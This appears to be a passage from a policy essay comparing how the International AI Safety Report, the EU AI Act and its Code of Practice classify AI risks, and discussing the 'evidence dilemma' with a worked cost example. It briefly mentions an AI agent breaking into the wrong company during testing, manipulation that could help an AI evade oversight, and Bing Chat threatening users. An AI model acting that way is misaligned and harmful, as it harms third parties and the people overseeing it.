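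Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

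The crash is as hard to classify as the agent's break-in. Nobody wanted a death, so malicious use doesn't fit. Malfunction is a poor fit because engineers had turned the brake off, and systemic risk is too, because a single test car is not wide adoption.

The Safety Report's "systemic risks" cover only part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. They named monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy as harms with structural causes, and the interim report has a section on each under systemic risks. Their leading example was nuclear stability, but none of the three editions has a section on it. More importantly, the report uses "systemic" only for AI's effects on society and covers society's effects on AI elsewhere.

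In 2024, Bengio listed developers' incentive to release products quickly among the "cross-cutting risk factors", a separate part of the risk chapter for causes that contribute to several risks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues discussed the pressure to put speed first in the chapter on risk management, as an institutional challenge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described such pressure as a cause of accidents, whereas Bengio and colleagues now treated it as a reason why accidents are hard to prevent. Someone who reads only the risk chapter could easily miss it.

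A second change is that structure was a way of looking at any risk, including apparent accidents, whereas "systemic" is a category for particular risks. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a category reserved for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries and would partly overlap with misuse and accidents. The Safety Report tied "systemic" to wide deployment, which made the category's boundary clearer but left out the Uber crash.

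"Accident" also disappeared from the headings. The policy brief *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) still used the word for AI failures in cars, power plants and hospitals. Others thought it excused too much. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader described a middle ground of disasters that nobody intends but that result from negligence. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. "Malfunction" avoids this argument because it describes only the machine, but that is little help when people made the important decision, as at Uber.

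The nearest forerunner of the whole scheme is a discussion paper on frontier AI that the UK government published in October 2023 for the Bletchley summit. It sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The government's consultation response of February 2024 used almost the same list, with "autonomy risks" in place of loss of control. The same government commissioned the Safety Report, which may well have started from this outline. The report widened "loss of control" into "malfunctions", which also covered faulty products and bias, which the discussion paper had treated as a societal harm.

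### What the three editions put under the headings

| Heading | Interim report, 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content; disinformation and manipulation; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
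| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The interim report and the 2025 edition each have thirteen sections under these headings, and the 2026 edition has eight. All four topics under malicious use remain, but bias is no longer a topic under malfunctions, and systemic risks has two topics instead of six. One of those two, human autonomy, is new and covers effects such as weaker critical thinking and reliance on AI companions.

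Market concentration and the global research divide also lost their sections, though the writers did not list them among the topics they had left out. India's minister still wrote in his foreword that the edition reviews the "concentration of power".

Bengio said the decision to narrow the scope followed extensive consultation. He and his colleagues expected other assessments to cover the broader concerns. They also argued that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited, so a careful review is most valuable there.

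These reasons justify a shorter report but don't fully explain which topics stayed. The 2025 edition listed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations together as well-established harms. The 2026 edition dropped bias and privacy but kept the others, even though it acknowledged that the evidence on AI-generated media was now robust. If the only criterion had been to keep poorly understood risks, it should have dropped AI-generated media too.

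A better explanation may be that fake voices and images become more dangerous as the technology improves, whereas a biased hiring tool can do damage without being advanced. But privacy is hard to exclude on that basis. The UK government's 2025 edition warned that malicious actors could use AI to infer sensitive facts about people from large amounts of data, and more capable models would presumably do this better.

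The main argument against the omissions is that the remaining list gives a misleading impression. Malicious use accounted for four of the thirteen sections in 2025 and four of the eight in 2026, although the writers had not concluded that criminals cause a larger share of the harm. Bias mostly arises when respectable institutions use AI for ordinary purposes, and the interim report's examples were healthcare, recruitment and lending. With bias left out, AI risk looks more like a problem for the police and less like one for employers and banks. Bengio and colleagues reasonably warn that their chapter is not exhaustive and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, but people who see only the headings will not read that warning.

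The plan to leave the broader topics to others has only partly worked so far. Five months later, the United Nations published findings on bias, privacy and the environment, but they mention copyright only in passing, once in connection with training data and once in a list of legal frameworks that may have to adapt. The panel's first comprehensive report may fill the gap in 2027. Until then, a government that wants an international assessment of AI and copyright has to go back to the Safety Report's 2025 edition.

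### Who uses the split and who sorts otherwise

The 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy is the clearest case of adoption, since it repeats all three headings and credits the Safety Report. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are a more doubtful case. They list malicious use and systemic risks, but have separate entries for bias and loss of control, which the Safety Report had grouped under malfunctions. The guidelines share two terms with the Safety Report but not its rule for sorting risks, and both terms were common enough by then to have come from elsewhere.

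China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity authorities published in September 2025, also has three categories: risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application, and risks that follow indirectly from its application. Wrong medical advice would probably count as an inherent risk, voice-cloning fraud as an application risk, and job losses as an indirect risk. The Safety Report also puts these examples in three separate categories, but the Framework does not sort them by intention. An engineer who misconfigures a system and a criminal who abuses it could both create application risks.

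The frontier AI risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, is closer to the Safety Report. It has four categories: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Separating loss of control from accidents makes sense, since a system that nobody can shut down and a chatbot that invents a drug interaction need very different responses. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for all three editions of the Safety Report, which may explain some of the resemblance.

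The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, classifies each risk in several ways. Its first version contained 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications. Slattery and colleagues recorded separately whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after deployment. They also assigned each risk to one of seven subject domains. The agent's break-in is much easier to describe this way, as an unintended harm that an AI system causes before deployment. But the whole scheme is too complex for a minister to remember or fit in a speech, unlike the three headings.

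The UN panel organises its findings by subject as well:

1. AI science, advances and trajectories
2. Applications in science, health, education and agriculture
3. Economic implications
4. Security, systems and environmental implications
5. Human rights, information and democracy
6. Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
7. Management, governance and reliability

The Safety Report's three categories do not appear together in the main text of the United Nations report. "Malicious use" occurs as an ordinary phrase rather than a heading, in passages on cyberdefence, open-source models, and chemical and biological technologies. "Systemic risk" has other meanings there. In one passage it refers to conflict and collusion among AI agents, and in another to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. "Malfunction" does not occur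 as a category.

The panel knew the three-way split, since it repeatedly cites the 2026 edition. Its report did not adopt the split, though it apparently did adopt the definition of general-purpose AI. The most likely reason is that the panel must report on opportunities as well as risks, and the three categories cover only risks. A chapter on health, for example, can include both the screening of 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease and the danger of doctors relying on a general-purpose chatbot.

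Sorting by subject also separates discussions of the same risk. In its chapter on security, the panel treats bias as a failure of AI to match human values. In a passage on human rights, it treats bias as a violation of the right to non-discrimination. Those descriptions suggest different remedies, one from engineers and the other from courts.

### Does the split hide too much?

Critics object that such schemes conceal responsibility, power and overlapping causes. The Safety Report itself supplies good evidence of the overlap. It discusses manipulation under malicious use, but reports in the same section that products designed to keep users engaged can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it. It adds that manipulative content could erode public trust across a society, and could help an AI system evade oversight in a loss-of-control scenario. The section therefore contains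 examples of all three categories, and it refers readers to the other chapters where the topic also belongs.

Responsibility is a more mixed case. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make pornographic images of their classmates. The label "malicious use" points to the pupil, although a company built the app and somebody else may have released the model behind it. Bengio and colleagues also discuss measures that are up to developers, including safeguards in AI systems and the removal of sexual content from training data. Policymakers who borrow only the heading could overlook the developers' role.

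The objection about power seems stronger against the 2026 edition, since the earlier editions at least had a section on market concentration. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations, and make many decisions about safeguards and release. A classification by type of harm has no natural place for this fact, because the same few firms may contribute to frauds, faulty answers and job losses. The UN panel, by contrast, presents the small number of frontier developers as one of its main findings.

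The best defence of the three headings is that they divide up the work well enough. A government can send voice-cloning fraud to the police, dangerous medical answers to a product-safety regulator, and the decline of entry-level jobs to the labour ministry without a complete theory of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew similar practical conclusions from their own categories. They noted that people worried about misuse consult specialists in other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, while people worried about accidents consult machine-learning engineers. They argued that a structural perspective also requires social scientists and historians.

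This defence works for clear cases, which may well be the majority, but it fails for the agent that attacked the wrong company. The police would find no criminal, the product regulator might have no authority over a product not yet on sale, and the labour ministry would have no reason to be involved. Under a subject-based scheme, the case would at least go to whoever handles cybersecurity, though the scheme would not establish whether they should examine the agent, the test or the developer's deadlines.

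Much of the trouble comes from stopping at the first question answered "yes". In the voice-cloning case, the criminal's intention is enough to label the incident malicious use, but it is still worth asking why a bank accepts a voice as proof of identity and why anyone can clone one so cheaply. Bengio and colleagues' definitions let a risk belong to more than one category, so an agency could ask all three questions about every incident, but it would then have to involve more offices and decide which one leads.

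## Two meanings of "systemic risk"

In the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, the heading "systemic risks" covers job losses and the weakening of people's independent judgement. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal category for dangers from the most capable models, such as help with making a biological weapon. Both uses differ from the older one in finance, where the term describes how one failure causes others.

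### The older meaning in finance

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) describes the financial meaning as the potential collapse of an entire financial system through interconnected failures. The connections between institutions matter more than the size of the first loss. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund, which had lent it money, could not repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled their money out of other funds, and companies that relied on those funds for short-term loans had trouble borrowing. A bank with few such connections could lose just as much to fraud without any systemic effect.

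EU law had loosened the term before the AI Act. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks. *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment under the DSA* (2023), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, summarises the four areas they must cover, which include illegal content, fundamental rights and harm to minors. A platform can do damage in all four without one institution's failure causing another's. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, the Digital Services Act uses an open list of risks instead of a definition. The drafters of the AI Act may have taken the term from the Digital Services Act, since they had some of the same harms in mind, but they did define it.

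### The definition in the AI Act

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

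The condition about spreading is the closest to the financial meaning of the term. The condition about capabilities is further from it, because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the category changes as the technology advances. If only the three best models can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and two years later two hundred models can, far more people have access to that guidance. Under a literal reading, however, the danger is no longer specific to the most advanced models.

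Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act also relies on how much computation a model's training took. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. That is a hundred times the figure in the Commission's guidelines for recognising a general-purpose model. The Commission can also put a model in the category itself, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists that advises the EU and is separate from the UN panel. It can change the threshold as technology develops, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

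Under the AI Act, a model can become a "model with systemic risk" before anyone has identified a particular danger in it. Bank regulators similarly designate certain banks as systemically important, partly because of their size. The Act resembles financial regulation more in how it designates models than in its definition of "systemic risk".

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The definition does not specify which dangers a company should look for. The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of this gap. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

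The chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies that sign the Code must consider all four and look for other risks. The suggested examples include risks to the environment and economic security, and concentration of power. These other risks count as systemic only if they meet the conditions in Article 3(65).

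The Code's four risks do not follow automatically from the definition. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, used the same definition but grouped the Act's examples into disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health (including weapons), and harmful bias. It had no separate group for loss of control, and it included bias, which is not among the Code's four.

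The choice drew criticism. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) objected that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". In its comments, *EU AI Act*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face also criticised how the draft interpreted systemic risk. In the final version, risks to fundamental rights are one of the general types that companies search for, but discrimination is only an example.

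The Code's drafters said they had taken "international approaches" into account, as does recital 110 of the Act. The recital's phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, so the summit that led to the Safety Report probably also contributed to the EU's idea of systemic risk. This would explain why the 2025 edition has a section close to each of the Code's four risks. The Safety Report and the Code largely agree on which dangers from advanced AI deserve attention, but they differ on which to call systemic.

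### A biological weapon and a lost job

Suppose someone with little training asks a new chatbot for help making a biological weapon, and the help makes an attack more likely. The Safety Report classes this as malicious use because a person intends the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

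The same case is a systemic risk under the AI Act because weaker models could not have given the help, the danger to public health is foreseeable, and other companies' products built on the model might give it too. In the financial sense, it would be systemic only if the attack also set off a chain of failures among banks, however many people might die.

The EU classification would not apply if the would-be attacker used a specialised biology model that the Act did not count as general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a borderline model that meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, and argues that restricting the rule to general-purpose models obstructs its purpose.

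By contrast, the Safety Report counts job losses as systemic when thousands of employers use AI instead of hiring junior writers. The UK government's 2025 edition defined systemic risks as societal risks of deployment "beyond the capabilities of individual models", whereas the AI Act requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary models can write product descriptions, so these job losses would probably fail the Act's first condition. The Act might still cover them if a company concluded that a much more capable model threatened "economic security", one of the Code's examples.

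The Act addresses employment elsewhere, in the "high-risk" category that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) contrasts with systemic risk. That category covers software that ranks job applicants, but not an employer's decision to use AI instead of hiring people.

In a third case, which fits the financial meaning, many banks use the same AI model to detect fraud, and a fault in it makes them all block legitimate payments at the same time. The 2025 edition discussed such single points of failure under systemic risks and warned that there was no established method for modelling their effects. Recital 110 of the AI Act mentions chain reactions and the disruption of critical sectors. But if the model were old, the law might not treat its fault as systemic, because the fault would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

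| Harm | In finance | In the Safety Report | In the AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Not systemic in itself | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Not systemic in itself | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
| Cyber offence | Systemic if failures spread between institutions | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
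| Harmful manipulation | Not systemic in itself | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Job losses | Not systemic in itself | Systemic risk | Largely outside the category |
| Many banks relying on one faulty model | Systemic | Systemic risk in 2025; no section in 2026 | Depends on the model and the fault |

The Safety Report does not classify any of the Code's four risks as systemic, and its 2026 edition uses the term for two other topics.

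### Attempts to reconcile the meanings

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report warned, in a note at the start of its section on systemic risks, that its use of the term was "not identical" with that of the AI Act. It described the Act as applying the term to models with a high impact on society. The warning was useful, but it conflated the risk with the class of models that present it, which the Act keeps separate. The section on systemic risks in the 2026 edition has no such note.

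Uuk and colleagues tried to bring the literature together under the EU's definition. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and used them to derive 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. The categories include the economy, which covers effects on the labour market, and warfare, which covers chemical and biological weapons, so the taxonomy treats both job losses and biological attacks as systemic.

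It does this by applying the definition loosely. Uuk and colleagues quote Article 3(65) in full but take systemic risk to mean large-scale societal risk, and their search terms included "structural risk", "existential risk" and "societal harm". They did not test whether each risk was specific to the most advanced models. Their list is a good starting point for a company that wants to overlook nothing, but it uses "systemic" to mean little more than "large". The taxonomy was also a first version based on a rapid review, and they did not assess whether any of the risks was plausible.

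Uuk and colleagues also found that systemic risks tend to be cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden event, which fits the Safety Report's meaning better than the EU's. Job losses, for example, build up over years. The Code, by contrast, lists speed among the features that can contribute to a risk being systemic, and a biological attack could begin on a single day.

Another approach is to change the law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* recommends dropping both the restriction to the most advanced models and the requirement of an impact on the EU market. One reason it gives is that less advanced models also hallucinate, meaning they tend to state falsehoods. These changes would bring the EU's meaning closer to the Safety Report's and make it easier to include large job losses.

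The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the opposite. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Their position seems more practical as long as "systemic risk" triggers expensive duties. A small company can do little about the labour market, and testing its model for effects on national employment would be mostly wasted effort.

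### What the clash costs

The simplest problem with having two meanings is that readers can draw false conclusions. An official might read in the Safety Report that job losses are a systemic risk, read in a summary of the AI Act that developers must reduce systemic risks, and tell a minister that European law requires developers to prevent job losses. Both premises are accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow because "systemic risk" means something different in each. Translation doesn't remove the ambiguity. In French, for example, "risque systémique" is correct for both meanings.

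A company that trains a frontier model and also runs a very large platform has to assess "systemic risk" under two EU laws. According to *AI Act and DSA*, by the French research group Chair AI Regulation, the AI Act concerns a model's capabilities, while the Digital Services Act concerns risks at the level of the platform. A single assessment might satisfy neither law. Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow in the group, asks in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* whether developers will exploit the unclear wording of Article 3(65) of the AI Act.

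Some documents avoid the ambiguity by using another term. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code's chapter about systemic risk but describes its subject as "catastrophic risks". American readers may find that clearer. However, a company's lawyers then have to check whether every systemic risk in the Code also counts as catastrophic in the company's own document.

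In talks between governments, the difference in meaning could go unnoticed for longer. Two delegations might promise to cooperate on systemic risks from AI, one expecting joint tests for biological weapons and the other expecting research on employment. They would discover the difference when they divided the budget. All of these problems are easier to foresee than to document, and people who worked on the texts are unlikely to confuse the two meanings. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, while also chairing the Safety Report. Carina Prunkl, who co-wrote the taxonomy, was later a lead writer of the 2026 edition. Officials who see the term only in summaries are more likely to be confused.

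### Can people cooperate without agreeing on the term?

Research in science studies suggests that a loosely shared term can be useful. In *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer studied the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director wanted evidence for theories of evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve Californian nature, and trappers wanted to be paid. They worked together successfully without agreeing on why the work mattered.

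Star and Griesemer attributed this partly to "boundary objects", which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise. For example, the collectors' maps of California emphasised trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline of the state.

"Systemic risk" has some of these qualities. Almost everyone can agree that AI might harm society on a large scale, and this vague agreement may be enough to start a meeting or fund a study. A government that had to settle the meaning first might never get to discussing what to do. Each institution can still use a stricter definition for its own work, as the EU does.

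The comparison with the museum fails because the Safety Report and the Code share a phrase but no clear example among the topics they name as systemic. The museum's collectors and biologists had different maps but could point to the same valley on them. "General-purpose AI" is a much better boundary object, because its definitions differ on whether to include specialised biology models but all include GPT-4.

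Cooperation at the museum also took effort. The director gave amateur collectors standard methods for labelling specimens and recording where they had found them, so that biologists could use their specimens. The note in the 2025 edition helped a little in the same way with the term "systemic risk", and restoring it would take two sentences.

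## What the evidence dilemma claims and whether it holds

The "evidence dilemma" is about when a government should regulate, whereas "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" help it decide what to regulate. A government can err by acting on an AI risk before the evidence is firm or by waiting until it is too late.

### How the wording changed

The term "evidence dilemma" does not appear in the executive summary or glossary of the UK government's interim report of May 2024. The nearest equivalent there is a passage on slow regulation, in which the writers warned that a law might be outdated by the time a government had put it in place. They kept most of this passage in 2025 and added a paragraph on the evidence dilemma directly below it. The new paragraph describes a different problem, because even a parliament that could pass laws overnight wouldn't know which laws to pass.

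According to the UK government's 2025 edition, AI sometimes advances so rapidly and unexpectedly that policymakers must make decisions with little scientific evidence. Early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting might leave society unprepared or, if capabilities improve suddenly, "make mitigation impossible".

The writers' example of a sudden risk was academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The example shows how quickly a risk can grow. In the autumn of 2022, an education ministry that proposed new exam rules because of chatbots would have had almost no evidence to cite, and a year later the same rules would have been late. But schools could still respond by moving essays into supervised exams, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that waiting can make mitigation impossible. Models that anyone can download are a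 better example for that claim. If a developer publishes one and later finds a dangerous flaw, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

Bengio and colleagues restated the dilemma several times in the 2026 edition, in slightly different words.

| Passage | If governments act early | If they wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, key findings | Measures may be ineffective or unnecessary | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may become impossible |
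| 2026, executive summary | Ineffective measures may become entrenched | Society may be vulnerable to serious harm |
| 2026, introduction | Measures may be ineffective or even harmful | Society may be vulnerable to potential risks |
| 2026, glossary | Regulations may be ineffective or unnecessary | Serious harms may occur without adequate safeguards |

The 2026 executive summary and introduction make acting early sound worse than it did in 2025, and waiting sound slightly better. An unnecessary measure wastes money until somebody repeals it, but an entrenched one may waste money for decades. None of the three 2026 passages mentions that mitigation could become impossible. These changes may only be editorial, but they make the case for waiting look stronger.

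A rule based on training compute, like the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, could become an entrenched mistake. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more compute when people use it, which may make such thresholds less effective. A company could then stay below the threshold with a model as capable as those above it, and changing the law would take time.

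The 2026 edition also attributes the missing evidence partly to a lack of scientific understanding. In one study, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Some harms of this kind may become visible only after people start using a product, so a government that waits for evidence may have to let some of the harm happen first.

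The other cause is that developers have information outsiders lack, such as safety problems they found while building a model and the results of internal tests. The phrase "evidence dilemma" covers both causes, but only the lack of scientific understanding requires waiting for new research. A government can order developers to hand over what they already know.

In Entman's terms, the dilemma is a frame. It defines the problem as deciding without evidence, names the pace of AI as a cause, and favours a remedy. Bengio and colleagues say they summarise what is known about the risks to ease the dilemma, so their assessment is part of the remedy for the problem it describes. That doesn't make the description wrong, but a different frame could have put more emphasis on who is withholding the evidence.

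### Older versions of the worry

The British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. Once the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could do something about dust, but nobody could have confidently predicted how far cities would come to depend on cars. By the time this was clear, people had already built the suburbs.

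The evidence dilemma has the same structure as Collingridge's dilemma, but Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, while the 2026 executive summary warns about rules becoming entrenched. He also assumed that nobody could know the important consequences early on, whereas Bengio and colleagues attribute part of the ignorance to companies that do not share what they know. The effects of AI can also appear sooner, since cheating with AI spread through schools in a year, whereas cars took decades to reshape cities.

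Collingridge had little faith in forecasting. He advised people to choose technologies and policies that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. His advice applies to AI rules as much as to AI, and it is more specific than anything in the description of the evidence dilemma.

The precautionary principle also concerns action under uncertainty. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because this is an instruction, the Safety Report could not have adopted it without breaking its own rule of neutrality on policy. Principle 15 is also aimed mainly at one of the two mistakes, using uncertainty as an excuse for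 delay, although the word "cost-effective" offers some protection against overreaction.

The evidence dilemma treats regulating too early and waiting too long as equally serious mistakes, so ministers can cite it whether or not they want to regulate.

### A worked example

Suppose a government fears that criminals will soon use AI agents to empty bank accounts on a large scale. It could require banks to add a second identity check. The numbers in this example are invented, and the amounts are in millions of euros.

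- The probability that the risk is real is p = 0.1.
- If it is real, the loss will be L = 1,000.
- The identity check costs C = 20.
- The check averts a share e = 0.5 of the loss.
- If the risk is real, convincing evidence arrives in time with probability q.

Assume also that there are no false alarms. If the risk is not real, a government that waits never pays for the check.

A government that acts now always pays for the check and, if the risk is real, still suffers half the loss. Its expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L, which is 20 + 50 = 70.

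A government that waits incurs no cost unless the risk is real. If the risk is real and the evidence arrives in time, the government introduces the check and its cost is C + (1 − e)L. If the evidence comes too late, its cost is the whole loss, L. Its expected cost is therefore p[q(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − q)L].

Comparing the two expressions and simplifying gives the condition under which acting now is cheaper:

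C(1 − pq) < p·e·(1 − q)·L

The left side is what the government can expect to save on the check by waiting, and the right side is the extra loss it can expect from being too late.

| Chance that evidence arrives in time | Left side | Right side | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 19 | 25 | 70 | 76 | Act |
| q = 0.8 | 18.4 | 10 | 70 | 61.6 | Wait |

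The two choices cost the same when q is 0.625. Two ministers could therefore agree on how likely the fraud is, how much damage it would do and what the check costs, and still disagree about what to do because one has more confidence in the warning system.

The result also depends on p, the probability of the risk. Acting would have the lower expected loss only for q below about 0.21 if p were 0.05, but for q up to about 0.83 if p were 0.2. If p were below 0.04, waiting would have the lower expected loss even if the evidence never arrived in time.

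The most important omission is whether the government can undo the measure, which can change the answer even if the danger stays the same. If the check becomes entrenched and costs 40 instead of 20 when the risk turns out not to be real, the expected cost of acting rises from 70 to 88, and waiting becomes cheaper even at q = 0.5. If the government can instead repeal the check early enough to recover half of the original 20 when the risk is not real, the expected cost of acting falls from 70 to 61, and acting becomes slightly cheaper than waiting at q = 0.8.

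The model also assumes that a late measure works as well as an early one, which is false for an AI system that thousands of people have already downloaded. In other cases, a government that waits may learn enough to design a better measure. Real warning systems also produce false alarms, which make waiting a worse option.

Finally, the model adds up all costs regardless of who pays them. Here banks would pay for the check, while customers might lose their savings. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on people other than the developer, so a company may have financial reasons to wait even when acting would be better for society.

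### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The model treats q as fixed, but a government can influence how soon evidence arrives. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government may make evidence harder to collect by demanding too much of it before acting.

Their first reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other researchers could learn little from it. If a government refuses to require incident reports until it has evidence of many incidents, it may wait a long time, because companies have no duty to report them.

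The existing evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people. Subtler biases remain, for example in the words a model associates with different groups, and these are harder to detect.

A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a spacecraft with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

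Casper and colleagues' solution depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information.

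They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully or partly adopted 14 of them, and the UK had adopted one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

The bank example shows how much such a rule could be worth. Suppose a duty to report early cases of AI fraud raises q from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected cost of waiting falls from 76 to 61.6. If the reporting duty costs 5, the total is 66.6, which is cheaper than either waiting without the duty or introducing the identity check now.

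A sceptic could reply that more reports do not necessarily mean more evidence, because the company decides what to look for and has good reasons to write as little as possible. Casper and colleagues themselves quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. A reporting duty might therefore produce hundreds of pages from which lawyers have removed the useful information.

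Casper and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, for instance by courts that compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. None of the seven jurisdictions they surveyed gave courts this power. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that several jurisdictions had developed transparency and incident-reporting frameworks, but that it was too early to know how useful they would be. In the bank example, a reporting duty that raised q only from 0.5 to 0.55 would reduce the cost of waiting by 2.4, which is less than the duty's own cost of 5.

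One of Casper and colleagues' main targets was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. The article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. It also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what already exists. For example, a chatbot that repeats facts about a virus from a standard textbook probably adds very little.

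This position is easier to defend than its critics sometimes suggest, because it requires stronger evidence only for stronger commitments. A ban on a type of model would need strong evidence, but a duty to report incidents would not. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 *Science* article, Bommasani and his co-authors also argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as respond to it. By then the two sides supported many of the same measures.

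They still disagree about motives. Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its authors. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

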